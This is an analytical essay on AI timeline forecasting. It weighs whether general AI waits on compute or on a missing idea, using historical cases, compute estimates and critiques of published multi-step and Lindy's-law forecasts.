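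The central idea was therefore 23 years old by the time of AlexNet, counting from LeCun's network, or 33 counting from 1979. It had needed data as well as computing power. Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* credits AlexNet's success to both ImageNet and graphics cards. Graphics cards became easy to program for such work in about 2007 and ImageNet appeared in 2009, which is too close together to separate the effects of the two.

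*AI Generations* (2025) nonetheless calls the period from the 1950s to the 2010s an age of algorithmic innovation, and describes ideas as the limiting factor in the early decades of that period. That may be right about the 1950s and 1960s. It doesn't fit image recognition after 1989, although even in 2011 a researcher might have thought better algorithms were the main thing missing.

### The transformer

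Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper of 2017 used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 80 times what AlexNet took. Sixteen graphics cards of the kind used to train AlexNet in 2012 could have run them in about eight weeks, if the models had fitted in their memory. A well-funded laboratory could therefore have done the work in 2012, so the computing power was available about five years before the idea.

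Whether the transformer was held back by a missing idea or by a lack of compute depends on when the idea began. Schmidhuber's history traces a simplified version of the transformer to 1991. If that counts as the idea, it came more than 20 years before the compute it needed. The 1991 version lacked important parts of the 2017 design, so 1991 seems too early, but there is no neutral rule for how much of a design has to exist before the idea counts as found.

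In the second test, an LSTM has to match a transformer on modern hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as a transformer at 2023 budgets, extrapolating from small experiments. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would delay language models by less than four years. The delay could be much longer because LSTM training is hard to spread over many chips.

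| Advance | Met last | How long the other requirement had waited |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at Kasparov's level on a special machine, 1997 | Compute | Search methods: over 40 years |
| Chess at Kasparov's level on a PC, about 2006 | Better programs | Compute: about 10 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Compute and data | Convolutional networks: 23 years |
| First transformer, 2017 | Idea | Compute: about 5 years |
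| Transformer the size of GPT-3, 2020 | Compute | Idea: 3 years |

Chess and the transformer each appear twice because whether they waited for ideas or for computing depends on what counts as the advance. The fourth row would be the better precedent if general AI required only one demonstration on a small computer, and the fifth would be better if the idea works only in a very large system.

### How much compute discoveries use

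In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever used the same history to argue for a new "age of research". He pointed out that AlexNet was built on two graphics chips and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. He agreed that compute had been the obstacle in the 1990s, when people with good ideas could give only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. But he thinks there is now enough compute to test most ideas, and that another hundredfold increase wouldn't transform what AI can do. He thinks the success of scaling left "more companies than ideas" because it led everyone to do the same thing.

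Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately. People adopted it because it kept working at larger and larger scales, so a laboratory with 50 ideas and little compute couldn't tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history, but said that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. He has an obvious interest in this being true. The company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

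They were partly talking about different uses of compute. The first demonstration of the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Showing that it worked at the scale of GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23, or 7,500 times as much. How much compute the failed attempts used is unknown. A hundred failures (an invented number), each the size of the transformer paper, would have used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventy-fifth of what GPT-3 took. For the transformer, the large-scale test therefore probably used most of the compute.

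Barnett looked at a larger set of discoveries, 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained in it, and noted the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Many of these were ways to do the same calculation more efficiently, which researchers can test without training a whole model, though the tests may need many chips at once.

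For the rest, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. This is faster than chips were getting cheaper, but only about half the yearly multiple for the largest training runs, so the experiments behind a typical published discovery have been getting smaller relative to those runs. If Barnett's trend continued, the median would be about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

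Barnett also considered two hypothetical limits on the compute any research project could use: the amount used to train GPT-2, and eight H100s, a type of AI chip common in 2025. About half the innovations would still have been possible under either limit. He concluded that such limits alone wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and noted that researchers under a limit would learn to use their compute more carefully.

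The small size of the experiments Barnett counted doesn't show that β, the response of discovery to compute, is low. He counted only experiments reported in the paper that introduced an innovation, so failures and most later tests at scale are missing. He also measured whether a discovery would have been possible, not how soon somebody would have made it. Twice as much compute might let researchers find the same idea in half the time, even if the successful experiment was tiny.

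### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them with a lot of compute. In one set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM had together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions. An influential earlier estimate had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

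Next they trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 30 million weights. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of a modern transformer's avoidable error and 14% of an LSTM's. The early transformer improved almost as fast as the modern one. So the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, while most later refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

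Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. For someone with only 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 amounts to a gain of about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach the budgets of 2023. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two big changes account for most of it in either case. Training an LSTM with 10^21 FLOP would test most of the extrapolation. At the price Greenblatt gave in 2025, that would cost about $700, or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars once careful tuning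 and the LSTM's poor use of modern chips are included.

Discovering a better balance between model size and training data took a lot of compute. Chinchilla, the paper that established it, used about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper. Researchers had published a different rule two years earlier. They got it wrong partly because their models were too small, but also because they left some of the weights out of their count and used an unsuitable training schedule. More careful small experiments might have come closer to the right answer.

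Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which all algorithmic progress depends on scale, so better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. A burst of new ideas from automated researchers would then have no effect until there was enough hardware. Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT experiments "show conclusively" that a single efficiency factor is the wrong model. The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers supports this, but the same experiments found that most of the smaller improvements hardly depend on scale, so the extreme case would describe them poorly.

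### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the steady exponential growth of both METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute since about 2019. In their model, this pattern means that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If their model is right, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by about the same factor. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and for 95% after adjusting for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. The curves flattened slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive.

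In their forecast, harder milestones are delayed more. AI systems make most or all of the progress toward easier milestones while compute is still growing quickly, so a slowdown after 2028 delays those milestones little or not at all. Most of the progress toward a harder milestone, such as month-long tasks with 80% reliability, happens during the slowdown.

The model's untested claim is that only experiments improve algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and find that the forecast stays the same if labour and compute grow at similar rates. They think similar rates are plausible even in a slowdown, because companies would cut back on both. Similar rates also mean that the historical record can't show how much each contributed to better algorithms.

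As a made-up example, suppose that half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from better algorithms, and that compute and the number of researchers grew at the same rate. Now suppose compute growth halves while hiring continues as before.

| What improves algorithms | Fit to the past | Speed of progress after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute only | Perfect | 50% of the old rate |
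| Compute and researchers equally | Perfect | 63% |
| Researchers only | Perfect | 75% |

Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt the first row. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the speedup shouldn't have happened unless experiment compute grew much faster than training compute.

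Investment also makes it harder to tell whether ideas or computing power caused an advance. When AI looks promising, investors pay for more chips, staff and data at once, so a good idea can cause the growth in computing power that later seems to explain the progress. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Hippke's test of Stockfish gave only 30% to 50% for recent chess programs. The two studies cover different periods, so their results don't directly conflict, but Hippke's method separates computing power from ideas more convincingly because it changes the hardware while keeping the program the same.

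Estimates of algorithmic progress have a similar problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, all roughly threefold to fourfold. Their close agreement doesn't show whether the gain came from a stream of new ideas or from using a few old ideas at larger scales.

### Data as a third requirement

*Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016) summarises the suggestion by Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, that advances in AI had waited mainly for data. He found that the most publicised advances of the previous 30 years came, on average, about 18 years after their key algorithms were proposed, but less than three years after their key datasets became available. He concluded that collecting good datasets might bring breakthroughs much sooner than searching for new algorithms.

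A short delay between a dataset's release and a breakthrough is weak evidence that data was the obstacle. People collect a dataset when they think a problem is nearly solvable, and datasets usually serve one task, whereas people can find new uses for an algorithm decades later. The comparison also leaves out compute. AlexNet came three years after ImageNet but only two years after the release of the graphics cards it used, so by the same reasoning compute mattered even more.

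Still, a lack of good data can delay an idea's success. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives reinforcement learning as an example. A system that learns from its successes has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. According to the essay, the method began to work well for language models partly because better training data had made them good enough to get some answers right by chance. The basic idea of reinforcement learning is decades old, so someone who saw only its recent success might mistake the effect of better data for that of a better algorithm.

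Patel and Han also found that data contributed more than model design to the efficiency of small language models. They give two reasons why this could mislead a forecaster. One is that large models can tolerate poor data better than small ones, so careful filtering may help them less. The other is that many improvements in model design keep training stable, or fit a model into memory, on very large computers. The first of the two tests undervalues these improvements because they would look almost worthless on an old machine, even though modern systems depend on them.

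Data could also hold up future progress. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a fixed stock can improve it only so far. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which laboratories now use widely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines such objections, including that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data bottlenecks would slow rapid progress but not stop it.

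To account for data, the two-date model needs a third date, when enough data becomes available, and general AI arrives on the latest of the three. A forecaster who leaves out the third date could mistake a lack of data for a missing idea. Once compute has passed the threshold, the two look the same, because in both cases computing power keeps growing and general AI still doesn't arrive.

### Which advances enter the record

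The examples aren't a fair sample of past problems. People study chess because it has an unusually long history and a clear measure of success. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no sudden jump worth more than ten years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. Someone replying to Christiano's proposal objected that choosing a problem with such a long and steady record excludes those that a single insight solved. Grace had a similar worry about her own study of six fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that she advised readers to treat her estimates as optimistic, partly because problems that are improving quickly attract more attention and problems with good measures probably improve faster.

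Hindsight also makes ideas look older. Once a method succeeds, historians search for its precursors and usually find some, but they search less hard for the precursors of methods that failed. In 1991, nobody could have known which of hundreds of proposals would turn out to resemble a transformer. Dating an idea from its first appearance therefore exaggerates how long a lack of computing power delayed it, because people also had to recognise that the idea was worth pursuing.

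Barnett's sample has the opposite bias, because it includes only ideas that somebody found with the compute available at the time and that developers then adopted. It would exclude ideas whose advantage appears only at 10^27 FLOP, because until recently nobody could have tested them. If the missing idea is of that kind, the small experiments behind past discoveries are a poor guide to how much compute it will take to find.

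## One forecast from two views

The record of past advances doesn't settle whether general AI still lacks an idea. A forecaster who isn't sure needs a model that covers both possibilities. Let q be the chance that no idea is missing, so that existing methods, steadily improved, will produce general AI once there is enough compute. Then

F(t) = q F_C(t) + (1 − q) F_joint(t).

F_C(t) is still the chance that compute has reached the threshold by time t, and F_joint(t) is the chance that by then compute has reached the threshold and the missing idea has been found.

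If q is 1, the formula reduces to F_C, the compute-anchored forecast, because only the compute date matters. If q is 0 and existing computers are already big enough, it reduces to F_I, the insight-centred forecast, because only the idea date matters. A forecaster who accepts that an idea is missing can still get the compute-anchored answer by setting the discovery hazard very high.

| Input | Insight-centred view | Compute-anchored forecast |
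|---|---|---|
| Chance that no idea is missing (q) | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Discovery hazard | Low, or unknown | High, or irrelevant |
| Effect of experiment compute on the hazard (β) | Near 0 | Substantial |
| Compute threshold | At or below what exists today | Above today's largest training runs |
| Better algorithms | One of them supplies what is missing | Each lowers the threshold a little |
| Why past attempts failed | Nobody knew what to build | The computers were too small |
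| Effect of a freeze on compute | Small | Large |

Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, gave a compute-anchored forecast in a 2025 podcast. They guessed that AI would do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people in 2034 or 2035. They expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times more than the largest runs at the time. One of them thought the hardest tasks might need 100 times more than that, or 10^31 FLOP, which could come by 2034. Cotra's median for short horizons is also 10^31 FLOP. Neither researcher made the date depend on a particular discovery, so in effect they set q close to 1. One gave a 90% interval from 2027 to about 2050, which is wide enough to allow for a missing idea, but we can't tell how much of the width is due to that possibility.

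### When nobody knows whether an idea is missing

This example reuses the two-date model's invented inputs, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. The compute date has a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 3, the discovery hazard is 7% a year, and the two dates are independent. In the middle column, the chance that an idea is missing is 50%.

| | No idea is missing (q = 1) | Even odds (q = 0.5) | An idea is missing (q = 0) |
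|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Within 4 years | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| Within 10 years | 98% | 73% | 49% |
| Within 20 years | almost 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Median | 4.0 years | 6.0 years | 10.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 7.8 years | 23 years | 33 years |

The median of the mixed forecast is closer to that of the compute-anchored forecast, but its 90th percentile is closer to that of someone who is sure an idea is missing. In about 80% of the arrivals in the first four years, only compute was lacking. After ten years, nearly all of those compute-only arrivals have happened, and in 96% of the remaining arrivals people were still looking for an idea.

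Compute therefore governs the early part of the forecast and the idea governs the tail. Changing one input at a time makes this clear.

| Inputs | Within 2 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, as above | 14% | 6.0 years | 23 years |
| Compute grows half as fast | 9% | 10.4 years | 24 years |
| Discovery hazard doubled | 16% | 5.2 years | 12 years |

Disagreements about chip supply affect this forecast mainly over the next decade. They hardly change the chance that general AI will still be missing in twenty years, which depends mostly on q and the hazard.

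These inputs are slightly inconsistent. About 9% of the compute distribution lies in the past, so the inputs include cases where computers are already powerful enough and no idea is missing. In those cases, general AI would already exist. Excluding them raises the starting weight on a missing idea from 50% to 52% and delays the median by about three months.

As time passes without general AI, the weight on a missing idea also rises. Suppose six years pass. The chance of seeing no general AI by then was 25% if only compute was lacking and 74% if an idea was missing too, so the weight on a missing idea rises from 50% to 75%. After ten years, it is 96%. Even someone who began with 10% on a missing idea would be at 25% after six years and 71% after ten.

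The median remaining wait therefore falls and then rises. It is 6.0 years at the start and 4.6 years after six years without success, because the compute date is closer. After ten years without success, it rises to 9.0 years, because by then the failure mostly suggests that something other than compute is missing.

All this assumes a good estimate of the compute threshold. General AI could also be late because it takes far more compute than estimated. If the standard deviation of the compute date is 6 years instead of 3, ten years of failure raise the weight on a missing idea to only 78%. Forecasters who relied on compute can always explain a missed date by saying that the threshold was higher than they thought, and sometimes they will be right.

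Published forecasts show the same pattern. In the 2022 figures collected by Epoch AI, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 was 47% under the biological anchors model and 8% under the insights model. If the first is used for F_C and the second for F_I, multiplying them gives 3.8%, which is right only if an idea is certainly missing. If q is 0.5, the answer is 25%. Epoch's weighted average of five models had a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. Epoch interpreted such late dates as mostly futures that need several unforeseen breakthroughs. These numbers are too old to use now, but a forecast that mixes the two views will nearly always have a similar tail of late dates.

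### When the two dates depend on each other

The example multiplies F_I by F_C to get the joint probability, although the two dates probably aren't independent. Money that pays for chips also pays for researchers, and cheaper experiments may help to find the idea. On the other hand, a shortage of compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. A laboratory that can still improve its products by scaling also has little reason to look for new ideas.

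In another invented example, compute is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce over some period, and it affects the search for the missing idea in one of two ways.

| | Compute plentiful | Compute scarce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of the idea, if compute helps the search | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of the idea, if scarcity helps the search | 20% | 60% | 40% |

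Multiplying the averages gives 24% in both cases. The correct chance is 30% if compute helps the search for the idea, because the two requirements tend to be met together. It is 18% if scarce compute helps the search, because each requirement tends to be met when the other isn't.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a famous mistake of the first kind. In Britain's Clark family case, a paediatrician put the chance of one crib death at about 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But crib deaths tend to run in families, so a second is much more likely after a first. Epoch AI made a milder version of this criticism of Sandberg's brain emulation model, which draws its dates independently even though better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

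When a forecast has only two requirements, wrongly assuming they are independent can cause only a limited error. The joint probability can't exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities, and it can't be less than their sum minus 100%. In the worked example, if an idea is certainly missing, the joint probability after four years could be anything from 0% to 24%, while multiplying the two probabilities gives 12%. After ten years it has to be between 48% and 50%, because there is almost certainly enough compute by then. The median time until both requirements are met is between 9.9 and 10.4 years, whatever the dependence. So assuming independence is risky for early dates but almost harmless once either requirement has almost certainly been met.

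It gets much worse with ten requirements.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of general AI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

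Their target is more demanding than general AI as defined here. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for about what human labor costs or less, and to be used on a large scale. They listed ten things that have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They later did the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
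| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
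| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The first three steps matter most for general AI in the narrower sense, and their probabilities multiply to 3.8%. The first step is finding a missing idea. The paper argued that the algorithms of 2023 lacked something fundamental, because after decades of work AI still couldn't walk reliably, replace radiologists or simulate a worm with 302 neurons.

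People need twenty or thirty years of practice to become chemists or lawyers, and much of that practice has to happen in order because each attempt builds on the last. An AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another can't learn from them any faster than a human chef can. If general AI arrived in 2038 and learned only this way, it would miss the deadline however fast its computers were.

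The 16% estimate involved the most arithmetic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They thought a single neuron does roughly the work of a thousand artificial ones and keeps computing when it isn't firing. At 2023 prices, that much compute cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They were very unsure how much compute a machine would need compared with a brain, so they gave equal probability to ten possibilities, each ten times the last. They also expected computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. Of all the combinations of compute requirement and price, 16% cost less than $25 an hour.

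This result depends a lot on the starting point. If we lower only their estimate for the brain, by five orders of magnitude to around Carlsmith's central figure, the 16% becomes 66%. The first three steps then multiply to 16%, and all ten to 1.6%. The coarseness of the grid also matters. Several combinations cost exactly $25 and count as too expensive. If they counted as cheap enough, the original 16% would be 26%.

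### The multiple-stage fallacy

One objection is that splitting any event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example. In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which implied about a 2% chance of passing all six. After Trump had passed four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 74%.

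Yudkowsky identified three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of several steps. They use ordinary probabilities when they should ask how likely each step is in a world where all the earlier ones have succeeded. Such a world is hard to imagine properly, because a run of successes would show that their picture of the world was wrong. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every step they add lowers the overall probability.

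Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That was a fair request, because if every probability is conditional on the steps before it, the product is correct however much the steps depend on each other. The dispute is about whether people can estimate such conditional probabilities.

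Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated it. They wrote that their steps were general enough to cover different routes, and that they had adjusted each probability for the success of the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world and face a higher risk of war. Their best evidence that the method isn't rigged is the 41% estimate for 2100, which uses almost the same steps. They advised readers who think several steps would succeed or fail together to keep the estimate for the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing that with the first three steps gives 16% for the group and 1.7% overall.

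The 2100 figure shows that the method can produce large numbers, but not that the 2043 numbers are properly conditional. Finding algorithms as good as the brain's well before 2043 would be a reason to raise the estimates for fast learning and low running costs too, and a 16% chance for the third step seems to include little such increase.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* made the deeper objection that better algorithms, cheaper chips, more factories and better robots can partly make up for one another, so they behave like amounts in a sum. The commenter compared the paper's method to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, instead of one half, by requiring each of the five to be above average. The commenter conceded that this was unfair to the running-cost step, which does account for hardware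 and software making up for each other, but that made it harder to see what the separate 60% for algorithms was meant to measure.

Sanders replied that the remaining 40% was the chance of having no algorithm by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. People's answers are very different without the word "realistic". Another participant thought that 2023 algorithms would have about an 80% chance of producing general AI if trained with 10^50 FLOP. The two opinions hardly conflict, because nobody will have 10^50 FLOP within the forecast period. An idea that makes that much compute unnecessary is therefore still a missing idea for practical purposes, and q should be the chance of success with compute that people can actually get.

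The list is also lopsided, with five separate steps for things that could delay progress and none for surprises that could speed it up, such as a government programme on the scale of Apollo. Small omissions dominate a forecast as low as 0.4%. A hypothetical 3% chance that something unlisted brings transformative AI by 2043 anyway would raise the total to 3.4%, more than eight times the original forecast.

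### What has changed since 2023

Recent evidence bears on several of these inputs, especially the running cost. According to OpenAI's figures for August 2026, its research agents ran for about 25 hours per human working day, and the median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on them. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give a reliable hourly cost, because a few heavy users spent far more, but the figures suggest tens or perhaps hundreds of dollars per hour of running time. The agents aren't general AI, but if their work needed anything like the computing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain, it would cost thousands of times more.

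Chips have also improved faster than projected. The paper projected that performance per dollar would grow about 27% a year, or 38-fold over 15 years. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would grow about 400-fold over 15 years. The paper's 46% estimate for chip and power production also looks low now that yearly investment in AI is close to a trillion dollars.

Progress on the fast-learning step has been uneven. Laboratories have trained models in parallel on huge numbers of mathematical and programming problems that a computer can mark, and this has produced much of the recent progress without decades of practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had described this as one possible solution but thought it unlikely to be ready in time. Jobs whose results take months to appear are still a problem, and so is physical work. Sevilla and Edelman pointed out in 2025 that the interest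 on the price of a humanoid robot would exceed the minimum wage, and that the robot would do the work worse than a person.

AI has gone from unreliable chatbots to helping mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, so 60% looks too low for the chance that somebody will find the missing algorithms by 2043, although this progress doesn't show that nothing is missing. If we raise the probability of each of the first two steps to 80%, as an illustration, and use the recalculated 66% for the third, the three multiply to 42% instead of 3.8%.

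Sanders thought the biggest disagreement in the forum was about how much AI would speed up its own development. The paper had argued that early systems would be too expensive and unreliable to do so. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, counts against this. Such a speedup also affects nearly every step at once, which is hard to account for in a forecast built from separate steps.

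### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated a missing idea as one of many reasons to expect a long wait. Scott Alexander argues that even people who are sure an idea is missing shouldn't expect one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from 2026, takes the sceptics' main claim for granted and goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models will never become general AI, so it needs a new paradigm.
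2. The new paradigm will probably still use neural networks, and probably deep learning. What is missing is an advance about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning itself.
3. The transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning is sixteen. By Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, the next advance of each size should take about nine and sixteen more years.
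4. These are medians with a wide spread. There is a 25% chance of the smaller advance within three years and of the larger one within five.
5. Scaling up the new paradigm won't take long, because the laboratories already have the compute.
6. So there is a substantial chance of general AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, about when people who believe in language models expect it.

The second premise fits the best-known sceptics reasonably well. Alexander names Yann LeCun, who expects general AI to come from deep learning but not from language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus had answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander, with "Probably so." The premise would not hold for someone who thinks several ideas of this size are missing.

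The numbers in the third and fourth premises come from a simple formula. If the last comparable advance is a years old, the chance of another within t years is

t / (a + t).

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (9 years ago) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (16 years ago) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

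Alexander's figures are right, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer takes more than 27 years. Lindy's law supports a sceptic who hopes for decades of delay as much as it supports someone who expects three years.

The justification for the law is that we are probably not at a special moment. Someone at a random point between two advances has a 25% chance of being in the last quarter of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has passed. This is true for a gap of any length, so the history of AI can't show that the law is wrong on average, although the law can be badly wrong at a particular moment. Alexander's list of landmarks has the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1967 and then nothing until deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the law in 1976 would have expected to wait nine more years,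 but the wait was 34.

The answer also depends on which advance we count from. Alexander's list ends with models that reason at length before they answer, which date from 2024. If that was a comparable advance, the 25% point is only eight months away, compared with almost twenty years if we count from 1967. The law also gives absurd results soon after any advance. One year after an advance, it gives a 50% chance of another within a year and 91% within ten. Davidson rejected Laplace's rule for general AI because it produced exactly these numbers for 1956.

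Alexander considers the possibility that new paradigms get harder to find, and replies that growing numbers of researchers have usually made up for it. Because the field is growing so fast, he expects a shorter wait than the law predicts. That is plausible if the new researchers are looking for a new paradigm, but most of them work on language models.

A more serious problem is that a new paradigm may not be the right one. The transformer was a revolution, but by the first premise it was not enough. Suppose that one in three advances of that size supplies what general AI lacks. With a constant hazard in place of Lindy's law, to keep the arithmetic simple, the 25% point moves from three years to nine. If general AI instead needs any two advances of that size, the chance of getting both within three years is about 3%.

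The fifth premise is stronger. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. Greenblatt's point about affordable experiments supports him. However, Alexander's own list counts training on human feedback as a separate landmark in 2022, and ChatGPT depended on it, so some of the five years went into developing another idea. A new method might also run poorly on existing chips, as the LSTM did, or need a kind of data that nobody has collected.

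Alexander also argues that laboratories already have plenty of proposals for new paradigms and ignore them because scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals, and then progress would resume where it left off. The best forecast is therefore to extend the current trend, even for someone who believes that language models will fail.

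The first argument uses Lindy's law to guess when people will find an idea they don't have. This one assumes that somebody has already had the idea and written it down, since otherwise a few months of testing wouldn't be enough. That could be true, since the history of the transformer shows that people can overlook a good design until someone tries it on a large scale. But a long list of proposals is weak evidence for it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that people can make an outcome look likely by adding up the chances of many separate routes to it. Six proposals with a 20% chance each add up to 120%, which is impossible. The chance that at least one works is 74% if they are independent, and 20% if they all work or all fail together.

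If Alexander is right that laboratories neglect new paradigms while scaling works, the chance of finding the missing idea in any given year is low now and would jump when scaling stopped. The dependence between the idea and compute would then be negative, because a compute shortage would bring the idea sooner. The nine years without a new paradigm since the transformer would also be weak evidence of how long a serious search would take.

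Alexander's law can replace the constant hazard in the mixed forecast. With q still at 0.5 and the clock starting at the transformer, the median falls only slightly, from 6.0 years to 5.7, but the 90th percentile rises from 23 years to 36. If the clock starts at deep learning, the 90th percentile rises to 64. Alexander's main point still holds, because believing that an idea is missing doesn't rule out general AI within a few years. But under his law, there is also a real chance that general AI will take most of a lifetime to arrive.
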